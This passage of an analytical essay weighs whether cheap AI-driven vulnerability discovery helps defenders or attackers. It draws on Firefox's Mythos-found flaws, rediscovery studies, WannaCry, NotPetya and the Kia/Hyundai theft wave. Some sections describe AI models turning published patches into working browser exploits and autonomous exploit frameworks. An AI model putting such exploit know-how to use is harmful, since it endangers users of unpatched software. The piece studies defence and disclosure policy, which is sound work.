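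Attackers would then have a tenth as many flaws to look for. If their search had also become ten times as effective, they would find as many as before, and during the transition they would find more. In this model, defenders gain only if their search improves more than the attackers' does, if they get a head start, or if they catch new flaws before release.

The best older evidence that the stock of flaws can shrink comes from OpenBSD. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 releases over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), they found that the rate at which people reported flaws dating from the start of the study fell by a statistically significant amount. The fall was slow, since the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful about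 security, so most software has probably improved less. Some old flaws remained even in OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in 2026.

Defenders may be able to find and fix most of the flaws that attackers could find at a worthwhile price, even if countless obscure ones remain. Some theorists think the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited, and *Vulnerability Abundance* gives a formal proof that a program can contain infinitely many. But attackers have limited budgets, so only the flaws they can find at a worthwhile price matter.

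### How often two searchers find the same flaw

When Rescorla discussed his paper on a mailing list in June 2004, another member objected that other people tended to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. Two studies in 2017 tried to answer it with data.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1% of a typical stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and about 40% over the full 14 years. The average exploit remained usable for nearly seven years.

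Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Differences between the samples could explain much of the gap between this estimate and RAND's. Bug hunters often use similar tools on the same popular code, while RAND's group had kept exploits that were presumably hard to find. Both estimates are probably too low, because RAND couldn't see flaws that another government had found and kept secret, and nobody can report a flaw again once its maker has fixed it.

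Under Rescorla's rule, publishing a flaw that has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery is justified only if secret exploitation would do more than 16 times as much harm as exploitation after publication. If the chance of rediscovery is 20%, secret exploitation only has to do more than four times as much harm.

AI probably raises the rate at which separate searchers find the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered, and gives credit only for the exact flaw. Together, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeated runs found more, and splitting the same number of runs among different models found even more, because some models found flaws that others missed. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found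 one, and Kimi K2 found none.

A low success rate per run gives little protection when runs are cheap. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. In both tests, however, the models were told which files to examine, so rediscovery would be less frequent across a whole program. Even so, a flaw that a public model can find is much more likely to be found by someone else than one that took a human expert months to find, so fixing it is more useful.

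Defenders also have less time to find and fix flaws first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with early access to the best closed models have roughly four to seven months to use them before anyone can run an equivalent without supervision.

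### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had such a head start. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a file-by-file search, much like Anthropic's, in which the model found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

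Two of the flaws in Mozilla's published sample were 15 and 20 years old. Human experts and automatic testing tools had examined Firefox throughout that time, which supports Rescorla's suspicion that ordinary searching had left a large number of flaws undiscovered.

These fixes prevented far fewer than 271 attacks. Mozilla rates flaws that cause certain kinds of crash as high severity without checking whether anyone could build an exploit. An attacker also usually has to combine several flaws to get from a web page to the rest of the computer, although this means that fixing one flaw can break every exploit chain that relied on it.

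Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If he is right, anyone who searches the same code later should find fewer defects.

| Search of Firefox in 2026 | Flaws found | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fixed by early March | 22 | 14 |
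| Mythos Preview, fixed in April | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, reported in November | 81 | 81 |

The first row comes from Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) and the last from EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The number of flaws found rose twelvefold when a better model arrived, then fell by 70%. The fall is consistent with fewer flaws remaining, but the searches used different models and probably different amounts of computing, and the code had changed in between. A proper test would run the same model with the same amount of computing on the program before and after the repairs.

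There are certainly still flaws left to find. Mozilla fixed 167 security flaws in Firefox 159, released in late October, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The number of published advisories is a poor guide to the trend, because Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under one CVE number and now publishes an advisory for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). But 167 in a single release is several times what Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025.

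Mozilla's engineers were more cautious than Holley and wrote in May that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. They planned to have models check each change as programmers submitted it. In the earlier example, such checks would reduce the 50 new flaws added each year, which searching released software can't do.

Mozilla had also seen the benefit of removing a whole category of flaws. Researchers had escaped Firefox's protections by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each such flaw, Mozilla locked the templates used in the most sensitive part of the browser. It then saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Such a change works however many flaws there are, so it is especially attractive for programs where defenders can't hope to find them all.

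### From a confirmed flaw to an updated machine

Besides the cost of finding a flaw, Pesoli and colleagues count the cost of preparing a fix and of reviewing and shipping it. In the earlier example, each confirmed flaw cost $800, half for running the model and half for checking its reports. If each repair then takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, the total is $2,800, and a free model would reduce that by only 14%. Attackers don't pay for repairs, although they do have to build an exploit.

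Confirming that a reported flaw is real has become easier. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), by ISRG, the non-profit behind the web encryption service Let's Encrypt, says that AI-generated reports to open-source projects were often worthless in 2025 but now usually describe a real flaw. The reports are still frequently wrong about how serious the flaw is or whether anyone could exploit it, so a maintainer who sorts them by stated severity may work on minor flaws before serious ones.

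AI can also write patches. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of the flaws used in standard tests. "Plausible" means the patch blocks the original demonstration of the flaw and passes the program's existing tests. Someone still has to work out what else the change might break, adapt it for older versions that customers use, and schedule the release. Sistany argues that these steps account for most of the expense, but says he knows of no published breakdown that would settle it.

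Mozilla's experience suggests that fixing these flaws takes considerable human work. More than 100 people contributed code to its spring repairs. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. It also reports a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the flood of AI-found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

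A company with more confirmed flaws than it can repair has to ship its product with some of them unfixed. Sistany thinks fixing 60% of the flaws removes less than 60% of the danger, because companies tend to do the cheap repairs first. The expensive ones often involve the product's basic design, such as which parts trust each other, and a flaw there can give an attacker access to everything that depends on it.

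Suppose a company confirms 100 flaws, ten of which attackers would want. If it fixed 60 at random, it would leave about four of the ten. If it fixes the 60 cheapest instead, and eight of the ten are among the 40 most expensive, it leaves eight, so fixing 60% of the flaws removes only 20% of the danger. Sistany concedes that the link between expense and danger is weak. A memory error in code that reads files from strangers can be cheap to fix and very valuable to an attacker. His argument is plausible, but nobody outside these companies can test it without their records of unfixed flaws.

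Those records are dangerous because an intruder who steals a company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws gets instructions for reproducing each one and doesn't need to discover any.

After a fix is released, the owner of each machine has to install it. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which draws on more than a billion records of flaws that scanners detected on organisations' systems. Owners have a strong reason to fix known exploited vulnerabilities quickly, because attackers are already using them, but in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share left completely untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

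Staff may still have fixed more flaws than the year before. Qualys, a security company that contributed to the report, counted 295.8 million instances of such flaws in one year and 527.3 million in the next. If Verizon's percentages applied to those instances, the number fixed would have risen by more than a fifth, from 112 million to about 137 million, but the number left unfixed would have more than doubled, from 183 million to 390 million.

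All of this happened before the large AI searches of 2026, so they can't have caused it. Those searches therefore added more fixes for organisations that were already falling behind.

### When a fix shows attackers where to look

Attackers have long studied fixes to find the flaws they repair, and Rescorla mentioned rumours of the practice in 2004. In open-source projects, attackers can often see a fix before users can install it, because programmers add it to the public code days or weeks before the next release.

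In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, measured how much this helps an attacker. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor using the current version of Firefox. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

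A newcomer couldn't have done this for $1,000, because the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The published fixes also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. The team reported that flaw and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, which should make future attacks of this kind harder. But the flaw was serious, and it had survived six months of intensive AI searching.

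Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a newer model might succeed.

Fixing a flaw protects everyone who updates, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, which endangers everyone else until they update. The danger is greatest when no attacker already knew of the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship, release more often, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy works better for companies that don't publish their code, but it is still imperfect, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows updates without the source code.

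Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. Weekly releases shorten the period of danger but leave less time to test each change, which makes the outages Nadella warned about more likely.

### Browsers, volunteers and abandoned routers

Rescorla's rule gives very different answers for different kinds of software. Suppose an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it secretly for 30 days, and that each day of exposure does equal harm. Publishing then reduces harm if the chance of rediscovery exceeds:

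days exposed after publication ÷ (30 + days exposed after publication)

The exposure times below are invented but not extreme.

| Software | Average exposure after publication | Rediscovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 5 days | 14% |
| Business software that staff update by hand | 60 days | 67% |
| Router with no more updates, replaced after two years | 730 days | 96% |

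Even the 2017 rediscovery rates of 15% to 20% would justify publishing flaws in the browser. Publishing flaws in the business software is worthwhile only if attackers are likely to find them anyway. That may now be true of flaws that public models can find in a few dozen runs, but probably not of subtler ones. Publishing flaws in the router mostly informs attackers. It helps owners only if they disconnect the device or replace it early, and many won't hear about the flaw.

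Google has the money to work on every step of securing Chrome. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find flaws, sort reports and write fixes. Chrome reportedly fixed a record 429 flaws in June 2026. Mozilla is smaller, but it had free access to advanced models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios notes that it is well resourced compared with many open-source projects.

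Volunteer projects can get the same reports without the staff to deal with them. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and each repair takes five, which allows 104 repairs a year. If AI searches find 300 real flaws, 196 are still unfixed at the end of the year, and an attacker with a similar AI model can find many of them in the meantime. In Park and Park's model, openness to examination protects systems. Openness brings in more reports, but those beyond the 104th help this project only if they let the volunteer fix more dangerous flaws first, or if the finder supplies a tested repair.

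Smaller organisations that run the software also have to install large companies' fixes. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They expect firms that have relied on attackers ignoring them to spend more on security only after suffering serious damage.

Cheaper discovery favours defenders when they search first with tools at least as good as the attackers', repair dangerous flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and get each fix to users before attackers can learn from it how to exploit the flaw. Browsers come close to meeting all three conditions. Software that nobody maintains fails the last two, however good the search is, because no one repairs its flaws.

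Fixing flaws reduces losses only if attackers were relying on them. Phone spyware vendors have few substitutes for a chain of exploits, so each fix can leave their customers unable to spy on phones for weeks or months. By contrast, fixing 271 flaws in Firefox will hardly affect a ransomware gang that already has more stolen passwords than it can use.

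## Earlier cases in which attack methods became cheap

On several occasions before AI could find flaws, attack methods suddenly became almost free to learn. Security researchers have published flaws for anyone to use, an anonymous group leaked the US government's exploits in 2017, and online videos in 2022 showed people across America how to steal two makes of car. If the cost-share rule is right, attacks should have risen sharply where learning the method had been most of the cost of an attack, and much less where attackers also needed skilled labour or a way to get paid.

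To test whether cheaper attack methods increased harm, a good study has to account for attackers who merely switched from another method, and it needs a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway.

### Publishing a flaw

Once someone publishes a flaw, other attackers no longer have to discover it, though they may still have to build an exploit and find machines to use it on. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied how attackers respond to publication. They recorded the traffic reaching 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine separate weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for attempts to exploit each one. Searching afterwards let them recognise attacks on flaws that were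 still secret when the traffic was recorded. They found attempts to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

The study compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change over the same weeks in attacks on secret ones. It estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 1.4. The estimate is less certain than this range suggests, because nearly all of the increase came from three of the eight comparisons, each with a margin of error larger than the effect. The other five averaged about zero. A regression that allowed for differences between individual flaws put the increase at only 0.11.

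The study's evidence on fixes is contradictory. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per machine per day in the simple comparison but increased them by 0.17 in the regression. Fixes could have either effect, but attackers do seem to have learned from them. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a fix was released with the announcement, and 40 days after when there was no fix. The availability of exploit code made no significant difference, but the data had very little variation, so a difference would have been hard to detect. All the attacks were attempts against decoys that held nothing of value, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone's losses rose.

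How a flaw becomes public also matters. Some companies buy flaws from researchers and tell the software's maker before anyone else. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of security alerts. They found that flaws disclosed through such markets were less likely to be attacked than other flaws, that attackers made fewer attempts to exploit them, and that exploitation spread more slowly. Researchers choose which flaws to sell, however, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

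*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of a security flaw, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. According to a Temple University seminar summary of the study, the total volume of attacks didn't change. Attackers used a fully disclosed flaw more intensively but for less time. Losses could still rise, because early attacks come when fewer organisations have installed a fix, and the same number of attacks may do more damage when spread across more organisations.

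*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) reports by far the largest jump in attacks. Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's records from 11 million Windows computers to identify 18 flaws, made public between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had already been exploiting. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers by then. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

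Part of that rise could come from a change in what they counted, from downloads of malicious files before publication to detections by antivirus software afterwards. The largest multiples also start from tiny numbers. For example, a rise from three attacks to 300,000 is a 100,000-fold increase. Even so, the change in counting is unlikely to explain increases this large.

Attacks can rise after a flaw is published because the flaw becomes easier to learn about, and also because attackers who already knew about it no longer need to use it sparingly to keep it secret. AI could make attackers less sparing even without publication, if they come to assume that someone else will soon find the same flaw.

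These studies all count attacks on particular flaws, so they mostly measure which flaws attackers choose. When attackers can easily switch between flaws, as in the earlier example, attacks on one published flaw can rise sharply while the total number of attacks barely changes.

### The exploits that leaked in 2017

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of exploits widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, let an attacker take control of a Windows computer over a network without its user doing anything. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The leak gave everyone access to both the discovery and the code to exploit it on the same day.

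Four weeks later, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) that encrypted files. They demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock the files. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The leaked exploit's contribution is unusually clear because the ransomware already existed. Symantec found that nearly identical versions had hit a handful of organisations since February, using stolen passwords to spread. The main change in May was the addition of EternalBlue. The attackers already had the ransomware and a way to collect payments, but they were limited by the lack of a fast way into other people's machines, which the exploit provided.

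The attackers had collected only about $140,000 from roughly 330 payments, or fewer than one for every 600 infected machines, when they emptied their Bitcoin accounts in August. They had given victims the same few payment addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid, and word soon spread that paying didn't work.

The attack did far more damage than it earned the attackers. Britain's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the service at £92 million (about $120 million), more than 800 times what the attackers collected worldwide. Most of that money went on restoring computer systems after the attack. Estimates of the total damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. It could have been worse, but within hours a British security researcher registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, which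 turned out to stop the worm from spreading.

NotPetya followed in June. Its makers tampered with an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, which gave them a way into thousands of companies. The worm then spread using passwords collected from infected machines and two leaked exploits, one of which was EternalBlue. It displayed a ransom demand, which brought in only about $10,000, but victims had no way to recover their files. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. The American and British governments attributed the attack to Russia's military.

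The leak's share of that damage is much harder to estimate, because NotPetya's makers got into their first victims' networks without the leaked exploits, and stolen passwords let the worm reach machines that had Microsoft's fix. The worm would probably have spread less widely without EternalBlue.

In the earlier ransomware example, a successful attack cost the victim almost five times what the criminals earned. The 2017 attacks show that this ratio can be much higher when the malware is a worm that spreads by itself. They also show a limit to the argument that having few ways to make money from attacks holds down harm. Poor returns may discourage criminals from trying again, but WannaCry's victims had already suffered losses before its makers learned how few people would pay. Poor returns also don't discourage attackers who, like NotPetya's, aren't trying to make money.

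A public exploit doesn't always lead to disaster. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit, and researchers found nearly a million vulnerable machines exposed to the internet. A working exploit was public by September. Attackers used it that autumn to install cryptocurrency miners, but no large worm appeared. The exploit often crashed the target, which would have made a worm less effective. People remember 2017 because it went so badly, but they will overestimate the danger if they treat it as the usual result of a public exploit.

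### Two makes of car

Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, devices that stop the engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. Teenagers in Milwaukee learned an easy way to steal these cars and filmed themselves doing it. Their videos became popular across the country in June 2022.

Lack of knowledge was probably most of the barrier to this crime. Suitable cars were parked on ordinary streets, and someone who only wanted to drive around for an evening didn't need a buyer. The risk of punishment was also low, since police cleared only 9% of car thefts by arrest in 2022. The cost-share rule therefore predicts a large response.

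Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, used police records from 60 large cities to compare thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes before and after the videos spread. Thefts in the two groups moved in parallel until June 2022. Over the next 15 months, thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose from about 10 to about 75 per city per month. That amounted to about 64,000 additional thefts, which Rollins estimates cost the victims $210 million.

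Rollins used the number of Facebook friendships between each city and Milwaukee to estimate how many residents were likely to see the videos. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, total car thefts rose 22% more in the closely connected cities than in the others during the first six months. In the 60-city sample, thefts of other makes also rose, accounting for about one in six of the extra thefts in closely connected cities, so thieves weren't simply switching to the easier cars. Violent crime and drug crime didn't change. This is much better evidence of a net increase than any of the disclosure studies provide.

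Many of the additional thieves seem to have been new to the crime. The median age at arrest for car theft had been 31, but the increase was mostly among younger people. Arrests of people under 18 rose 27% more in closely connected cities, and arrests of those aged 18 to 25 rose 33% more, with no difference for those aged 31 to 35. Rollins found no sign that the typical new thief wanted to sell the car or use it in another crime.

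The videos taught a method and also showed teenagers that stealing a car could win them an audience, which Fortune (2023) calls "performance crime". Part of the increase therefore came from a higher reward, and Rollins can't separate that from the effect of theft becoming easier.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the method increased thefts by itself. In 2021, before the videos became popular nationally, theft claims for the two makes were more than 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin and more than 10 times in Colorado (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2021). Milwaukee's teenagers were already making videos by then, so Wisconsin's increase doesn't separate the effect of knowing the method from the effect of the videos. In Denver and Los Angeles, however, Rollins thinks the method spread through local criminal networks, which suggests that it was attractive even without a national audience.

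### What happened after the fix

In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that made some of their cars harder to steal. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares insurance claims for cars with and without the update during 2023 and 2024. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car.

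Updated cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the method no longer worked. Even a failed attack can therefore cause losses. The comparison adjusts for differences in location, model and driver, but owners who got the update may also have been more careful, for example by using a steering-wheel lock.

Thefts fell much further than the update can directly explain. By December 2024, theft claims for eligible Hyundais were 71% below their mid-2023 peak, although only 41% of those cars had the update. If the update prevented 46% of thefts of the cars that had it, it would have directly reduced thefts of all eligible cars by at most about 19% (41% × 46%). Even if it had prevented every theft of updated cars, the direct reduction would have been no more than 41%.

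Something else must have reduced thefts of the remaining cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the update and greater public awareness discouraged thieves from trying. An attempt is less attractive when a car might be protected. The craze may also have faded as the videos lost their novelty. If thieves were giving up on both makes, the gap in theft claims between updated and other cars should have narrowed. It did, from 53% fewer claims for updated cars in the Institute's 2024 bulletin, which covered only 2023, to 46%.

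The effects have still lasted for years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Kias and Hyundais accounted for 14% of American vehicle thefts in 2025, down from 21% in 2023, and that the Hyundai Elantra was still the country's most stolen model. A car without the update is much like a computer with an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability, whose available patch hasn't been installed.

### How theft follows prices

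Economists have better measurements of how criminals respond to rewards than of how they respond to costs. *The changing returns to crime* (Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin, 2019) used detailed records of items stolen in London from 2002 to 2012. It found that theft of an item rose significantly when its price did, both for 44 types of consumer goods and for jewellery, fuel and metal. Metal and fuel are useful cases because world markets largely set their prices, so London's thieves can't have caused the price changes.

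These results are also evidence about costs because, in Becker's model, raising the value of a theft has the same effect as lowering its cost. If a thief steals an item whenever its resale value exceeds the total cost of taking it, including the risk of punishment, then doubling every item's value makes the same thefts worthwhile as halving every cost. The elasticity of theft to price is therefore an indirect estimate of its elasticity to total cost, which the earlier examples set at 1.5 for illustration.

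Estimating the effect of cheaper discovery from a price elasticity requires multiplying the elasticity by discovery's share of total costs. Suppose the elasticity of metal theft is 0.5, another invented figure. Thefts would rise by 41% if the price of metal doubled or if thieves' total costs halved. But if finding the metal accounts for only 10% of thieves' costs, making that step free would increase thefts by 5%.

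Thieves can switch between goods, as attackers can between flaws, which complicates the comparison. If phones become more valuable and burglars take them instead of cameras, phone theft responds strongly to price even though the number of burglaries hasn't changed. The price elasticity of theft for a single good therefore tends to overstate the response of crime as a whole.

In another respect, price studies may understate the effect of making knowledge easier to get. A higher metal price gives people who already know how to steal more reason to do it, whereas a video can turn someone who didn't know how into a thief. Resale prices would not have predicted the wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts, because those cars were relatively cheap and losing value at the time.

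### What the large responses had in common

WannaCry and the car thefts had several features that cheaper discovery doesn't always bring.

| Case | Was the method ready to use? | Did many targets stay exposed? | Work for each victim | Did attackers need payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Almost none | They asked for it, but few victims paid |
| Kia and Hyundai thefts | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
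| Published flaw with no exploit | No | Often | Varies | Usually |
| Ransomware gang with an AI-found flaw | Only if AI also builds the exploit | Depends on how quickly owners update | About 200 hours in the earlier example | Yes |

AI increasingly supplies finished attack methods. The framework that Google reported in November 2026 turned published fixes into exploits without human help, so its users, much like people who downloaded EternalBlue, didn't have to write the exploit themselves.

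How long targets stay exposed depends on the software, so the closest parallel to the car thefts would be a flaw in a popular device that owners rarely update.

Making attack methods easier to discover does not by itself reduce the work an attacker must do for each victim. WannaCry avoided this work by encrypting whatever it reached, which caused enormous damage but earned almost nothing. Most criminals therefore have little reason to imitate it, but a government that wants destruction has a reason, and someone who wants attention might too.

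AI discovery also differs in how knowledge spreads. The 2017 leak and the car videos gave a huge number of people the same method at once, whereas someone who finds a flaw with AI can keep it secret. If thousands of people can run the same search with the same model, the effect could be close to that of publishing the flaw, but defenders would get less warning because no one would announce which flaw to fix. Finding flaws with AI also doesn't come with the audience that helped draw teenagers into stealing cars.

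The earlier methods also arrived one at a time. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue once, and the carmakers could write one update. After that, the number of exposed machines or cars could only fall. AI can keep finding new flaws. If each flaw stays useful for two years, one discovery a year gives attackers two usable flaws at any time, and ten a year gives them twenty. Many of those flaws would expose the same machines, so the number of victims might not rise tenfold. But installing the latest fix would no longer give owners the lasting protection it gave against WannaCry.

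## Attacks and losses since AI made discovery cheap

If a steady supply of AI-found flaws has increased harm, four numbers should have risen by December 2026: flaws published, flaws that attackers use, break-ins, and money lost. The number of published flaws has clearly risen. The CVE list gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cites a projection of 96,000 for 2026. The other three are harder to judge because most of the figures come from companies that sell security products or insurance, and each company counts something different.

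Figures that stop in June 2026 cover months in which few attackers had tools as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to only about 50 organisations in April, and public models still couldn't find the Chrome flaw in Xint's test in May.

### VulnCheck's count for January to June

In VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026, Garrity found that the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to his comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

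The median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attacks in the first month hadn't become more common, so the change probably comes from vulnerabilities that attackers first used one to three months after publication. Many machines are still exposed then, since organisations that fully fix a known exploited vulnerability take a median of 43 days.

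To isolate the effect of AI, Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted finds from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws on the two lists, or 1.3%, including flaws in Windows, Linux and the remote-access software BeyondTrust. Garrity compared this with the 1.4% for all flaws and found no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited.

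The two percentages aren't comparable, though. The 1.4% is 495 newly exploited flaws divided by the roughly 35,000 published in the same six months, but Garrity's full report shows that 148 of the 495 were more than a year old. Leaving those out lowers the rate to about 1%, and counting only flaws that attackers used within a month of publication lowers it to about 0.6%. The 1.3% for AI-found flaws looks slightly high against either figure, although some of those flaws may have been public for longer. It is also based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. AI-found flaws could therefore be no more attractive to attackers than others, or more than twice as attractive.

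### What those 14 flaws leave out

A flaw gets onto either list because someone says publicly that AI helped find it. Those who say so are mostly researchers reporting to the software's maker, since attackers don't announce their methods. When investigators catch someone using an unknown flaw, they can publish the flaw but usually can't tell how the attacker found it. If attackers had used AI to find 50 of the 495 exploited flaws, those 50 would be in VulnCheck's total, but none would be among the 14. One rare exception came in May, when Google caught criminals with a zero-day and could tell that it had been developed with AI.

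Many of the AI-found flaws were also published recently. In VulnCheck's data, about 39% of the exploited flaws had their first known attack within a month of publication, and about 70% within a year. Assuming the 1,061 AI-found flaws follow the same pattern, the 14 exploited so far would eventually rise to about 36 if all the flaws had been public for a month, or to 20 if all had been public for a year.

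Most of what AI has found isn't public. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing. Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those. He notes that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. He treats the gap between reported and published findings as a sign of hype, but slow repairs would also produce it. His count of exploited AI finds leaves out any unpublished flaw, even one that an attacker has found independently and is using.

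The number of exploited flaws also depends on who is looking for attacks. Two companies that protect WordPress sites, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of the 495 exploited flaws. Garrity thinks a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards came largely from such companies assigning CVE numbers to flaws in many more WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have been exploiting add-ons at about the same rate before anyone numbered the flaws.

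### Why Google's increase is larger

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, is more worrying. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

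Google counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, which excludes the old flaws that keep VulnCheck's total steady. If anything, this method understates the increase, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws disclosed in 2026 than those disclosed early in 2025. Google's figures also include July and August.

Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. That is about 130 a year, well above the 60 to 100 that Google saw in recent years, though Mascellino calls the rise marginal. About half of it comes from August, when there were 22. One would expect a month like that if attackers had begun to find more flaws themselves, but a single month isn't enough to show a trend.

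The rest of the increase is in n-days, which by subtraction rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and published demonstrations, which would make it easier to build exploits rather than to find flaws. But discovery can contribute indirectly, because attackers have more fixes to study when defenders find more flaws. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw on its own. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had started within a week. The AI discovery therefore led to harm, even if none of the attackers had used AI to search for flaws.

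Google also found that the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered are more serious than others. Half of them would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of them medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. About 3% of each group was rated higher. Google thinks the probably AI-discovered flaws are more serious largely because researchers tend to point AI agents at critical systems. It acknowledges that public data undercounts AI-discovered flaws, and calls the confirmed attacks on them an early indicator, not an established trend.

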